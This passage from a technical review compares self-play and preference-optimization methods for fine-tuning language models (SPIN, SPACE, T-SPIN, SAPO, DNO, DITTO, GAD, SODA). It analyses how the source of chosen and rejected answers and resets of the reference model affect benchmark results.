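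Resetting the reference model could help even with the old rejected answers. The reset returns every implicit reward to zero, so pairs that the model has already learned to separate regain their initial weight of 1/2. A run with a new reference model and the old rejected answers would have measured this effect.

### SPIN's gains shrink in a retest

Wang and colleagues reran SPIN in their 2025 work on SPACE, their proposed replacement for it. They trained for five iterations on 50,000 UltraChat prompts, starting from the same chat model (Zephyr-7B below) and from the original Mistral-7B. Their average covers the six earlier benchmarks and four others, including IFEval, which checks whether answers meet instructions such as a length limit.

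| Model and method | Start | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr-7B, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

On Mistral-7B, SPIN gained less than a point at its peak and then lost most of that gain. A drop in GSM8K from 40.3% to 34.7% accounts for nearly three quarters of the loss. The small gain fits the idea that SPIN's original success came partly from recovering performance lost during earlier SFT, since this model had no earlier SFT.

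On the six benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, Zephyr-7B's average score in the retest is 57.39 at the start, 61.18 after three iterations and 60.21 after five. The gain after three iterations is 3.8 points, compared with 4.8 in the original trial. The retest thus confirms most of the early improvement, but not the continued rise.

A difference in the training data may explain why the later iterations went wrong. In the T-SPIN trial, Wang and colleagues describe using 50,000 generated answers per iteration, all from the latest model, and the setup for SPACE appears to be the same. SPIN's official code also includes an older batch of rejected answers, which Alami and colleagues found to be necessary. If the retests also left out the later changes to the learning rate and β, they used a less stable version of SPIN.

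The two retests come from the same group and aren't independent. SPIN's scores on Zephyr-7B after the third iteration are identical to two decimal places on all eight shared tasks, so they probably come from a single model. Between the third and fifth iterations, however, SPIN's average on those tasks falls by 1.3 points in the SPACE paper but only 0.3 in the T-SPIN paper. IFEval ends at 11.8% in one paper and 22.9% in the other. With that much variation between runs, a decline of half a point is weak evidence about the method.

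### Scoring each answer separately

SPACE uses noise-contrastive estimation, with the previous iteration's model as the source of noise. SPIN compares two answers to the same prompt, whereas SPACE takes one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the dataset. With equal numbers of target and generated answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(y)) + \log \sigma(-r(y'))\big], \quad r(y) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}$$

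where y is a target answer and y′ is one from the previous model, p_t.

In the earlier example, the dataset contains answer A 60% of the time and the model writes it half the time. If the two sources contribute equally, 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 54.5%, of all the A's come from the dataset. The loss is lowest when σ(r(A)) equals this share, which requires r(A) = log(0.6/0.5). The new model must therefore give A a probability of 60%. Each answer has its own correct score here, whereas SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores.

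Wang and colleagues prove that the exact minimum of SPACE's loss is the data distribution, whatever the previous model was. SPIN has the same exact minimum when β is 1. SPACE in effect fixes β at 1, since its reward is the plain log-ratio. If Wang and colleagues ran SPIN at its usual β of 0.1, the trial compared two values of β as well as two kinds of loss. Running SPIN with β = 1 would help separate the effect of β from the effect of the loss.

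The two losses also differ in how long they keep pushing a rejected answer down. Suppose training has left a target answer's probability unchanged and lowered the log-probability of a rejected answer by 5. SPACE still pushes the target up with a weight of 0.5, but its weight on the rejected answer has shrunk to 0.007. SPIN with β = 0.1 gives both a weight of 0.38, so it still pushes the rejected answer down almost as hard as at the start. Because both probabilities depend on the same model parameters, this can make the target answer less probable too.

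Wang and colleagues observed that in SPIN's first iteration, the rewards of target and generated answers both fell, and the gap between them widened only because the reward of the generated answers fell faster. Under SPACE, the targets' reward rose in the first iteration and then hovered around zero in the next two. Wang and colleagues interpret the decline under SPIN as a gradual loss of the ability to write good answers, but SPIN's benchmark average didn't fall in that iteration on either model. The decline is at most a warning sign, because a specific target answer can become less probable while other good answers become more probable.

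SPACE also allows more generated answers than target answers, so the number of rejected answers can vary while the chosen ones stay fixed. Wang and colleagues generated 50,000, 150,000 or 350,000 answers per iteration for the same 50,000 targets. After one iteration, the averages on Mistral-7B were 50.18, 51.25 and 51.06. After three, they were 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75. The extra answers sped up early progress but did not raise the average by the third iteration, and training with the largest number took almost four times as long as with the smallest.

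The individual task scores show a trade-off that isn't visible in the averages. In the first iteration, increasing the number of generated answers from 50,000 to 150,000 raised the IFEval score from 27.0% to 36.1%. By the third iteration, the GSM8K score was 45.6% with 50,000 answers and 41.4% with 150,000. Using more rejected answers seems to have had a larger effect on which abilities improved than on the model's overall improvement.

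Like Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that extra passes over the first batch couldn't match a second iteration. They attribute this to stale rejected answers. Their test avoids one problem with Chen and colleagues' by keeping the amount of data the same, but the second iteration still resets the model against which SPACE measures probabilities.

### Does SPIN's loss become constant?

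Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for SPIN's instability in both papers. As the model improves, its answers come to resemble the targets, until the two no longer differ. The loss is then constant, so every model minimizes it equally well and it can no longer guide training.

This is true when the two answers in a pair are identical, since their implicit rewards cancel. But two answers sampled from the same distribution usually differ, and an answer hundreds of tokens long is very unlikely to match the target exactly.

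When only the distributions match, the loss still depends on the model. The old model remains optimal by the convexity argument that Chen and colleagues use in Theorem 5.2. For the logistic loss, it is the only optimum, because any change in the relative probabilities of possible answers strictly increases the expected loss.

The SPACE paper misstates SPIN's loss in a way that makes the claim look more general. Chen and colleagues apply the loss function to the difference between the two implicit rewards, ℓ(h(y) − h(y′)), whereas Wang and colleagues write ℓ(h(y)) − ℓ(h(y′)). With this second formula, the loss is indeed zero for every model when y and y′ have the same distribution, because the two terms have equal averages. The T-SPIN paper states SPIN's loss correctly but repeats the conclusion.

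The concern still has some merit, because the loss can be very flat. Suppose the dataset and the model both give A a probability of 60%, and the model then drifts to 90%. The expected loss rises from 0.693 to only 0.695 with β = 0.1, but to 2.51 with β = 5. With the smaller β, the loss does little to stop random differences between batches from moving the model away from the data. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to raise β at the end.

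Wang and colleagues also found lower average log-probabilities for the target answers than for the generated ones, which suggests that SPIN hadn't reached the data distribution when its scores began to decline. If it had, the two averages would have been equal. Overshooting, which should occur in theory under exact training with β below 1/2, is another possible cause of the decline. SPIN's average score on Mistral-7B did fall, rise and fall again, but five noisy scores aren't enough to confirm that pattern.

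### Adding an answer from the starting model

T-SPIN addresses the supposed vanishing difference by adding a third answer, y₀, which the starting model writes once, before training begins. The model has to prefer the target to its latest answer, and its latest answer to the original one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\alpha \log p_\theta(y|x) - \alpha \log p_\theta(y'|x)\big) + \gamma\,\ell\big(\alpha \log p_\theta(y'|x) - \alpha \log p_\theta(y_0|x)\big)\big]$$

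Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and γ (which they write as β) to 0.1, except in the first iteration, when γ is 0 because the latest model is still the starting model. The self-generated answer y′ is the rejected answer in the first term of the loss and the chosen answer in the second.

The first term pushes y′ down and the second pushes it up, with the first ten times as strong when the model prefers neither answer in either comparison. Once the target's log-probability is higher by 3, the first weight has fallen to 0.047, while the second is still 0.05 if y′ and y₀ remain equally probable. The two effects on y′ then roughly cancel, and training mainly raises the target and lowers the original answer.

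Wang and colleagues also removed the reference model from T-SPIN's loss so that the training signal would match the log-probabilities that govern what the model writes. They found that nearly half of the pairs in SPIN's second iteration had a target response with a higher implicit reward than the self-generated one but a lower log-probability. With T-SPIN, the targets scored higher on both measures, which then differed only by a constant factor.

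| Method on Zephyr-7B | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN without the third answer | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

On the same ten tasks, SFT on all 200,000 answers scored 42.01, higher than SPIN at any iteration. T-SPIN scored higher than SFT with a quarter of the target answers.

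IFEval and GSM8K account for nearly nine tenths of T-SPIN's gain. The starting model scored 2.8% on IFEval, compared with 23.6% for the base Mistral-7B in the SPACE trial. Since the starting model is a chat model derived from that base model, its lower score probably reflects a problem with the format of the prompts or answers. Much of the improvement to 31.1% may therefore be a recovery, like SPIN's on GSM8K.

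The version without the third answer helps test the theory because its loss depends only on the difference between the target and the latest answer. Wang and colleagues' argument implies that it should become unstable as that difference vanishes. Its average dipped slightly in the second iteration, then rose until the end and finished above SPIN's. Including the third answer added 1.7 points by the fifth iteration, but the comparison gives little support to their explanation of why it helps.

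T-SPIN's stability doesn't follow from the mathematics either. Without a reference model, the first term's exact minimum at α = 1 is proportional to p_data/p_t. If the previous model already matches the data, this ratio is the same for every answer, so the term favors a uniform distribution. In the example where the data give A 60%, suppose the starting model gave it 50% and the latest model has reached 60%. Exact training on the full T-SPIN loss would then move the model back to about 51%, whereas SPIN would leave it at 60%. T-SPIN's steady scores must therefore depend on stopping training well short of the minimum, as SPIN's do.

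### Using older and blended models

T-SPIN's third answer comes from the initial model, the earliest possible source of a self-generated answer. Other variants also move away from rejecting only what the latest model writes. Alami and colleagues use a blended reference model, a geometric mixture that averages the two models' log-probabilities and then rescales. Progress from earlier iterations then counts towards the reward. Suppose earlier training has already raised a target's log-probability by 10 relative to a rejected answer's. With an equal mixture and β = 0.1, the pair starts the next iteration with a weight of 0.38 instead of SPIN's 0.5, so training does less to widen a difference that the model has already learned.

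Yin and colleagues replaced SPIN's separate rounds with continuous training in Self-Augmented Preference Optimization (SAPO). The rejected answers come from a model whose parameters are a running average of the policy's recent parameters. This model rewrites a stretch of up to 256 tokens within the target answer and leaves the rest unchanged, so the two answers in a pair are much more alike than in SPIN. Each training step samples from a buffer of the 2,000 most recent pairs.

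Yin and colleagues used a dataset of only 7,600 conversations, in which GPT-4 Turbo had assessed answers from various language models. Because the dataset included rejected answers from other models, they could train on those or replace them with self-generated ones while keeping the same chosen answers. They tried both options with the DPO loss and with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which needs no reference model and includes an SFT term for the chosen answer. The scores are averages of the six leaderboard benchmarks.

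| Loss and model | Start | Dataset's rejected answers | SPIN | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama-3-8B | 62.12 | 63.26 | 64.38 | 65.21 |
| DPO, Mistral-7B | 63.92 | 63.63 | 64.57 | 64.68 |
| ORPO, Llama-3-8B | 63.01 | 66.57 | 65.24 | 67.36 |
| ORPO, Mistral-7B | 60.84 | 64.23 | 59.51 | 65.07 |

(For the first starting model, Yin and colleagues print an average of 63.95, but its six scores average 62.12.)

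This is close to the comparison missing from the original SPIN trial, and the result depends on the loss. With DPO, training on SPIN's self-generated answers as rejected examples scored about a point higher than training on the dataset's rejected answers. With ORPO it scored lower, by 1.3 points on Llama-3-8B and 4.7 on Mistral-7B, where SPIN ended below the starting model. Overfitting may explain SPIN's poor results with ORPO. SPIN trained for several iterations, and with ORPO each iteration repeats SFT on the same small set of answers. In a separate test of SAPO with ORPO on Llama-3-8B, Yin and colleagues found that longer training lowered the leaderboard average.

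Self-generated rejected answers might help correct a model's own faults. The Mistral chat model that Yin and colleagues used for the DPO runs tended to ramble, averaging 8,193 characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2. DPO on the dataset's pairs reduced the average only to 7,937, while SPIN reduced it to 6,683 and SAPO to 2,789. Other models' rejected answers may not contain a fault peculiar to this model, in which case training against them would do little to correct it. However, SAPO rewrites only short stretches, so it's unclear why it reduced the length so much more than SPIN did.

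Yin and colleagues also tried SAPO with fully on-policy rejected answers, using the ORPO loss on Llama-3-8B. The leaderboard average fell from 67.36 to 65.97 and IFEval fell from 50.4% to 36.7%, although MT-Bench hardly changed. They attribute the drop to rapid shifts in the policy and its data. The earlier derivation for the DPO loss suggests a related reason, that on-policy rejected answers mostly cancel out on average but still add noise to each step. But this test removed the averaged model and the buffer together, so it can't separate the effect of using older answers from the effect of having a steadier model write them.

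SAPO's rejected answers are only slightly out of date. If each step adds as many pairs to the buffer as it uses, an answer stays there for about a quarter of one pass through the data, whereas SPIN keeps its answers for at least two full passes. The better scores came from somewhat outdated answers, which is consistent with the mathematics, but SAPO and SPIN differ in too many other ways to tell from the table how old rejected answers should be.

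Yin and colleagues also used SAPO with the DPO loss to compare a fixed reference model with one that followed the averaged policy. Updating the reference model raised the leaderboard average from 64.45 to 65.21 on Llama-3-8B and from 64.50 to 64.68 on Mistral-7B, and IFEval scores rose by 3 to 4 points on both. SPIN also resets its reference model, and its second iteration added 1.32 points in the original trial, so the new reference model could account for a noticeable part of the gain that Chen and colleagues credited to repeated self-play.

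## Trials with a stronger model's answers or a handful of demonstrations

SPIN's starting model had already trained on the answers that SPIN used as targets, so it had little new to learn from them. Several other methods also use the policy's own answers as rejected examples, but pair them with answers from a stronger model or from one person's writing. Some use a judge to check which answer in a pair is better.

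### Checking the pairs with a judge

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) takes its name from game theory. Its derivation aims for a policy that, according to a judge, no other policy beats more than half the time. In the practical version from *Direct Nash Optimization*, the student is Orca-2.5, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, and GPT-4-Turbo is both teacher and judge. In each of three iterations, the student writes five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and GPT-4-Turbo scores these answers and its own on a six-point scale. A chosen answer must score at least 5, and the rejected one must score at least 2 points lower, or 1 point lower if the student wrote the chosen answer. The student then trains with the DPO loss on these pairs and a sample of pairs from earlier iterations.

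In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, another team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the student and GPT-4o as teacher and judge. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates against GPT-4-Turbo in the original study and GPT-4o in the replication, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
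| Starting model | 10.8 | 31.7 |
| SFT on good answers | 11.6 | 33.7 |
| DPO on other models' answers, ranked by GPT-4 | 19.5 | 37.0 |
| SPIN's rule: the teacher's answer always wins | 16.2 | 35.2 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins clearly | 21.6 | 38.0 |
| Full DNO, where the student's answers can also win | 22.6 | 43.9 |

In the original study, SFT also used GPT-4-Turbo's answers, so comparing it with SPIN's rule estimates what the rejected answers add. The difference is 4.6 points, which seems to contradict the claim that this kind of training is close to SFT, but insufficient SFT could explain much of it. The learning rate for SFT was only a tenth of that for most of the other runs, and two more passes over Orca-2.5's original SFT data raised the score to 15.9%, almost as high as SPIN's. Without the length correction, SPIN clearly beats the extra SFT, 16.1% to 8.2%, though its answers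 were almost twice as long.

In this study, SPIN's rule also lowered the student's accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems from 63.5% to 44.8%, compared with 54.2% after full DNO. GSM8K accuracy rose in the original SPIN trial, but from only 26.8%. This fits the earlier suspicion that SPIN's gains in that trial were partly a recovery from a poor round of SFT.

GPT-4-Turbo's scores provide a rough estimate of how often SPIN's rule would mislabel a pair. At the start, an average of 0.5 of the student's five answers scored higher than the teacher's. After two iterations of training only on pairs the teacher clearly won, the average was 1.3, or about a quarter of the answers. By then, the student's mean score was 5.21 and the teacher's was 4.87.

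In the next iteration, the judge kept only 9,900 new pairs of this kind, whereas SPIN's rule would have produced about 100,000. Training on the smaller sets still gave a final win rate 5.4 points higher than SPIN's. Better labels may not be the only reason. The filter also removed every teacher answer that scored below 5, so the remaining chosen answers were better on average, at least according to GPT-4-Turbo's scores.

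Full DNO adds pairs in which the student's answer beats the teacher's or another of the student's own. By the third iteration, the student beat the teacher in 64% of the new pairs. The DNO researchers call it imperative to learn from such wins, and the uncorrected win rate rose from 19.2% to 25.0%. But the length-controlled rate rose by only a point, and the answers became 24% longer. The replication showed the reverse pattern. Filtering added 2.8 points to the length-controlled rate, and allowing the student's answers to be preferred added another 5.9.

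The judge added a total of 6.4 points over SPIN's rule in one study and 8.7 in the other, but their results point to different sources for the gain. Neither estimate is precise. The replication ran each setup once, and switching between two learning rates changed some win rates by 5 to 10 points. In both studies, a GPT-4 model supplied the teacher's answers, scored the training pairs and judged the benchmark, which probably inflates the gains.

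Mathematically, a judge should help somewhat, because fresh rejected answers no longer cancel out once a judge selects the bad ones. In both studies, even DPO on other models' ranked answers beat SPIN's rule on the length-controlled measure, so the ranking seems to have mattered more than whether the policy wrote the rejected answers.

Good chosen answers still mattered when a judge was available. In the replication, leaving out either the teacher's answers or the older pairs lowered performance by 6 to 10 points.

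The DNO paper also reports a run that trained the initial model in a single pass on the pooled pairs from all three iterations. The length-controlled win rate fell from 22.6% to 18.6%, although the MT-Bench score rose from 7.48 to 7.70. The pairs were the same, but many of the rejected answers now came from later versions of the student than the one being trained. The reference model also stayed fixed, so this test can't separate the two effects either.

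### Learning from a handful of demonstrations

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO, which adapts a model to one person's writing using fewer than ten demonstrations. DITTO begins with a short round of SFT on these demonstrations. The model then writes several answers to each demonstration's prompt and is trained with the DPO loss, and these two steps are repeated with new answers.

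DITTO ranks the demonstrations above all of the model's answers, and answers from later versions of the model above those from earlier ones. In each batch, 70% of pairs set a demonstration against an answer from the latest version, and 20% set one against an answer from an older version. The remaining 10% pair answers from two different versions, with the later version's answer as the chosen example. Unlike SPIN, DITTO keeps the model from the initial SFT as the reference throughout.

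Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO with Mistral Instruct v0.2 7B on the writing of 20 authors, using seven texts from each for training. GPT-4 compared pairs of generated texts and picked the one closer to a text by the same author that the model hadn't seen. Across emails, blog posts and news articles, DITTO won an average of 77.1% of its comparisons with other methods, SFT won 65.3% and SPIN won 56.8%. DITTO and SPIN both use self-generated rejected answers, but with the same demonstrations only DITTO did better than SFT, which uses no rejected answers.

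People also preferred DITTO's outputs. Sixteen participants each wrote four demonstration emails and then compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT won 55.5%, and GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt won 51.6%. The study was small and didn't include SPIN, and many participants were PhD students.

Shaikh and colleagues then changed parts of DITTO one at a time, using the emails and blog posts.

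| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1 |
| No pairs between two versions of the model | 68.1 |
| No rejected answers from older versions | 63.6 |
| All rejected answers sampled at the start | 57.3 |
| Reference model reset at each iteration, as in SPIN | 45.8 |

Resetting the reference model did the most harm, and Shaikh and colleagues suspect that it caused overfitting. Each reset restores the full weight of pairs that the model has already learned to separate, so training keeps pushing it towards the same seven texts. Yin and colleagues found a small benefit from updating the reference in SAPO, but they used 7,600 conversations. The reset probably explains much of SPIN's poor result here, so that result is weak evidence of how SPIN performs on large datasets.

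Sampling the rejected answers only at the start lowered the win rate by 12.8 points. This tests the effect of fresh answers better than the SPIN and SPACE trials do, because the demonstrations and the reference model stayed the same. However, sampling only once leaves no later versions of the model to compare with older ones, so the test also removed the other two kinds of pair. The lack of fresh answers may therefore explain only part of the drop.

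Old answers also helped, since leaving them out lowered performance by 6.5 points. This agrees with the derivation, in which only outdated rejected answers push the policy in a consistent direction. The pairs between versions added just 2 points, about the standard error across authors in the main test.

Increasing the number of rejected answers per demonstration from two to ten also improved the win rate by 21% in relative terms, whereas SPACE gained nothing lasting from extra answers with 50,000 targets. Seven demonstrations give a model few examples of what to do, so contrasts with its usual style may help more. But Shaikh and colleagues didn't compare the model's own answers with rejected answers from another source, so generic text from another chatbot might work equally well.

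### A separate discriminator

In SPIN, the policy acts as its own discriminator, using its log-probabilities to distinguish target answers from generated ones. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model as the discriminator. Its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), is for teachers such as GPT-5-Chat that provide text but not probabilities.

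The discriminator begins as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a single score. It trains on pairs of teacher and student answers, with a loss that falls as the teacher's score rises relative to the student's. The student then writes a group of answers to each prompt and trains with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The two models alternate training after a warm-up, in which the student trains with SFT for one pass over the teacher's answers.

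*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ideal discriminator's score is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for an answer to the student's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. SPIN's best score has the same form, but SPIN pushes all the student's answers down, while GAD pushes some up and others down according to their scores.

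If p_T is the teacher, the ideal score gives the student an expected update (before GRPO rescales the scores) of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_T(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right] = -\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\|p_T)$$

The prompt term drops out because, as before, ∇ log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own answers. SFT reduces the opposite divergence, KL(p_T‖π_θ), which heavily penalizes the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher writes. The divergence in the formula penalizes the student for writing things the teacher seldom would. A small student that can't imitate all of its teacher's answers can keep this divergence low by concentrating on those it can. Ye and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment, where SFT spread the student's probability over all the teacher's outputs and GAD concentrated it on a group the student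 could imitate.

In the earlier example with two answers, suppose the teacher gives A 60% of the time and the student gives it 50% of the time. With fresh rejected answers, DPO's downward pushes on A and B initially cancel, so only the teacher's answers change the student. The ideal discriminator, by contrast, scores A at log(0.6/0.5), about 0.18, and B at log(0.4/0.5), about −0.22, so the student can learn from its own answers to write A more often.

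Ye and colleagues trained five students of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 200,000 chat prompts. GPT-4o scored their answers on a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o's own. The average was 47.1 before training, 48.9 after SFT on the teacher's answers and 50.0 after GAD. On prompts from three other datasets, SFT brought little or no benefit, but GAD improved every student. In almost all human comparisons, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

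The discriminator needs fresh student answers to work well. When Ye and colleagues trained it on answers from the student after SFT and then froze it, the student began to exploit its weaknesses after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the discriminator, they saw no such problem over thousands of steps. SPIN has a similar weakness in theory, because exact training against a frozen set of rejected answers overshoots the data when β is small.

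Older answers can still help when mixed with fresh ones. Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student, while the student trained only on fresh answers. This raised average chat benchmark scores by 1 to 2 points over GAD's usual schedule, with the same amount of discriminator training. The discriminator was also steadier, and its accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance once instead of six times. They attribute the improvement to the old comparisons, which keep the discriminator able to detect earlier faults that the student might repeat.

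*Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same contrast to images by adapting SPIN to Stable Diffusion v1.5. Training used only the winning images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between images. Since people had already selected these images, any improvement could come from copying them as well as from rejecting the model's own. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) uses the log-ratio between the generator's likelihood and that of a frozen earlier copy as the discriminator, so it needs no separate discriminator network. Its loss is computed on each image separately and has the same form as SPACE's, with the data distribution as its exact minimum. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies this objective to language models that generate many tokens at each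 step.

### Rejecting one batch of old answers

GAD takes a lot of compute because it trains two models and samples new answers at every step. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary DPO instead. The student answers each prompt once, before any training. SFT then trains a copy of the student on answers from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and DPO trains this copy to prefer the teacher's answers to the student's original ones. Training a 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours, compared with about 40 for GAD.

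SFT has changed the model since it generated the rejected answers, so they are already out of date when DPO begins. Unlike in SPIN, their gradients therefore don't cancel at the first step, and training moves the student away from its old behavior from the start.

On the chat prompts that Ye and colleagues used, four student models averaged 48.5 after SFT, 49.5 after GAD and 50.4 after SODA. But Chen, Wang and colleagues copied the scores for SFT and GAD from the earlier paper, so differences in setup could affect the comparison. They also didn't report a run that replaced the DPO stage with more SFT on the same answers, which would have shown how much the rejected answers contributed.

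They did vary the rejected answers while keeping the teacher's answers fixed, using two students with 3 billion parameters.

| Rejected answers | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 47.5 | 47.6 |
| The original student's | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| The other student's | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately poor ones from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| The student's, resampled at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
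| The student's, resampled at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |

Here it did matter who wrote the rejected answers. Training with the student's own answers as the rejected examples scored about a point higher than training with the other student's, and deliberately bad answers helped little. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that training against outside answers wastes effort on mistakes the student would never make.

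Resampling lowered the scores, in one case to slightly below the SFT result. Chen, Wang and colleagues say this is because the improved student's answers are no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. Mathematically, fresher rejected answers also bring DPO closer to SFT, which may be another reason. Resampling helped in DITTO, but there the model had only seven demonstrations. New samples may have exposed faults that appeared as the model overfitted to those demonstrations, and overfitting is less of a danger with a large set of teacher answers.

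Some of the same researchers later found the opposite, that a smaller model's wrong answers work better as rejected examples than the student's own. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, applied the SODA procedure to programming problems, with Qwen2.5 students of 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, all of which passed the unit tests, and every rejected answer failed at least one. The smaller model's answers produced a better student in all 18 combinations they tried, whether the student wrote its own answers before or after SFT. For a 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy was 59.7% with its own rejected answers and 63.3% with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

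Cai and colleagues suggest that the student's own failures are often near misses that share most of their content with a correct program. They tested this by choosing among several wrong answers from the same model that passed the same share of unit tests and had similar lengths. Rejecting the answers to which the student assigned lower probability worked better for every source, by at most 1.3 points. This is hard to reconcile with SODA's argument for targeting what the student is most likely to write.

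The two studies differ in their tasks and in how they checked answers, as well as in the source of the rejected answers. SODA used open-ended chat, where a judge may reward the student for dropping its own habits of style, and it never checked whether a rejected answer was worse. The programming study checked every answer for correctness. A student's own answers might therefore be more useful for correcting its style than for teaching it to program, but neither study tested both kinds of task with the same method.

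*Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) and *TeachBack* (2026) don't use a stronger teacher. In both, the chosen answer comes from the model with extra information in its prompt, and the rejected answer comes from the same model without it. TeachBack labels the pairs by origin, so an incorrect answer written with the extra information can be chosen over a correct one written without it. It also trains the opposite preference when the extra information is present, to keep the answers written with that information close to what the model can produce without it.

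## Controlled tests that change only one side of the pair

Most of the trials so far changed several things at once, such as the chosen answers, the rejected answers and the reference model. A cleaner experiment replaces one answer in every pair and keeps everything else fixed, as SODA's comparison of rejected answers did. Pan and colleagues ran several such experiments to test their claim that the results depend mostly on the chosen answers.

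### Five answers to every prompt

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through SFT but not preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, and checked that the model hadn't seen them during SFT. Each prompt had five answers from the datasets and Mistral models, which Pan and colleagues sorted into five tiers using scores from a reward model. On UltraFeedback, the average scores were −0.93 for the best tier, −3.22 for high, −4.18 for medium, −4.90 for low and −8.54 for worst.

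They then trained with DPO (β = 0.1) on pairs from different tiers. The UltraFeedback results are averages of three runs with different random seeds, and Pan and colleagues give no error bars. AlpacaEval 2 scores in this section are length-controlled unless noted.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
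| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

When the chosen answer was always the best one, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 33.6 to 36.5 as the rejected answers got worse. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen answers got better. Raising the chosen answer's reward score by one point added about 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while lowering the rejected answer's by one point added about 0.5. On Open Assistant 2, the effects were about 1.4 and 0.4.

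Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers dominates. Their results clearly support this on AlpacaEval 2, but less so on the other benchmarks. On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected answers from high to worst raised GSM8K and IFEval scores by 1.4 points each, slightly more than changing the chosen answers from low to best did. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, changing the rejected answers had more than half the effect of changing the chosen ones. Training on high/worst pairs (chosen/rejected) also gave higher scores than training on best/high pairs on every benchmark except AlpacaEval 2, even though the chosen answers were worse.

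Pan and colleagues also write that scores don't follow a steady trend as the rejected answers change. That holds for training on Open Assistant 2, but with UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all rise at every step as the rejected answers get worse. Open Assistant 2 is the smaller dataset and may be too noisy to show the trend.

This design separates the effect of the chosen answer's quality from that of the rejected answer's quality, but it can't show whether a rejected answer works better when the policy wrote it. The quality tiers may also differ in other ways, since weaker models probably wrote more of the low-scoring answers.

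### Holding the gap constant

When the chosen answers improve and the rejected ones stay the same, the gap in quality between them also widens, so either change could explain the higher scores. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback, varying the quality of the chosen answers and the size of the gap separately.

| Average score of chosen answers | Gap to rejected answers | AlpacaEval 2 |
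|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Throughout the table, AlpacaEval 2 scores rise and fall with the quality of the chosen answers, whatever the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the chosen answers' score by 2.2 points added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. With a gap of about 1.4, raising it by 3.0 points added 7.1. In both comparisons, the rejected answers improved by about as much as the chosen ones, which evidently did little harm.

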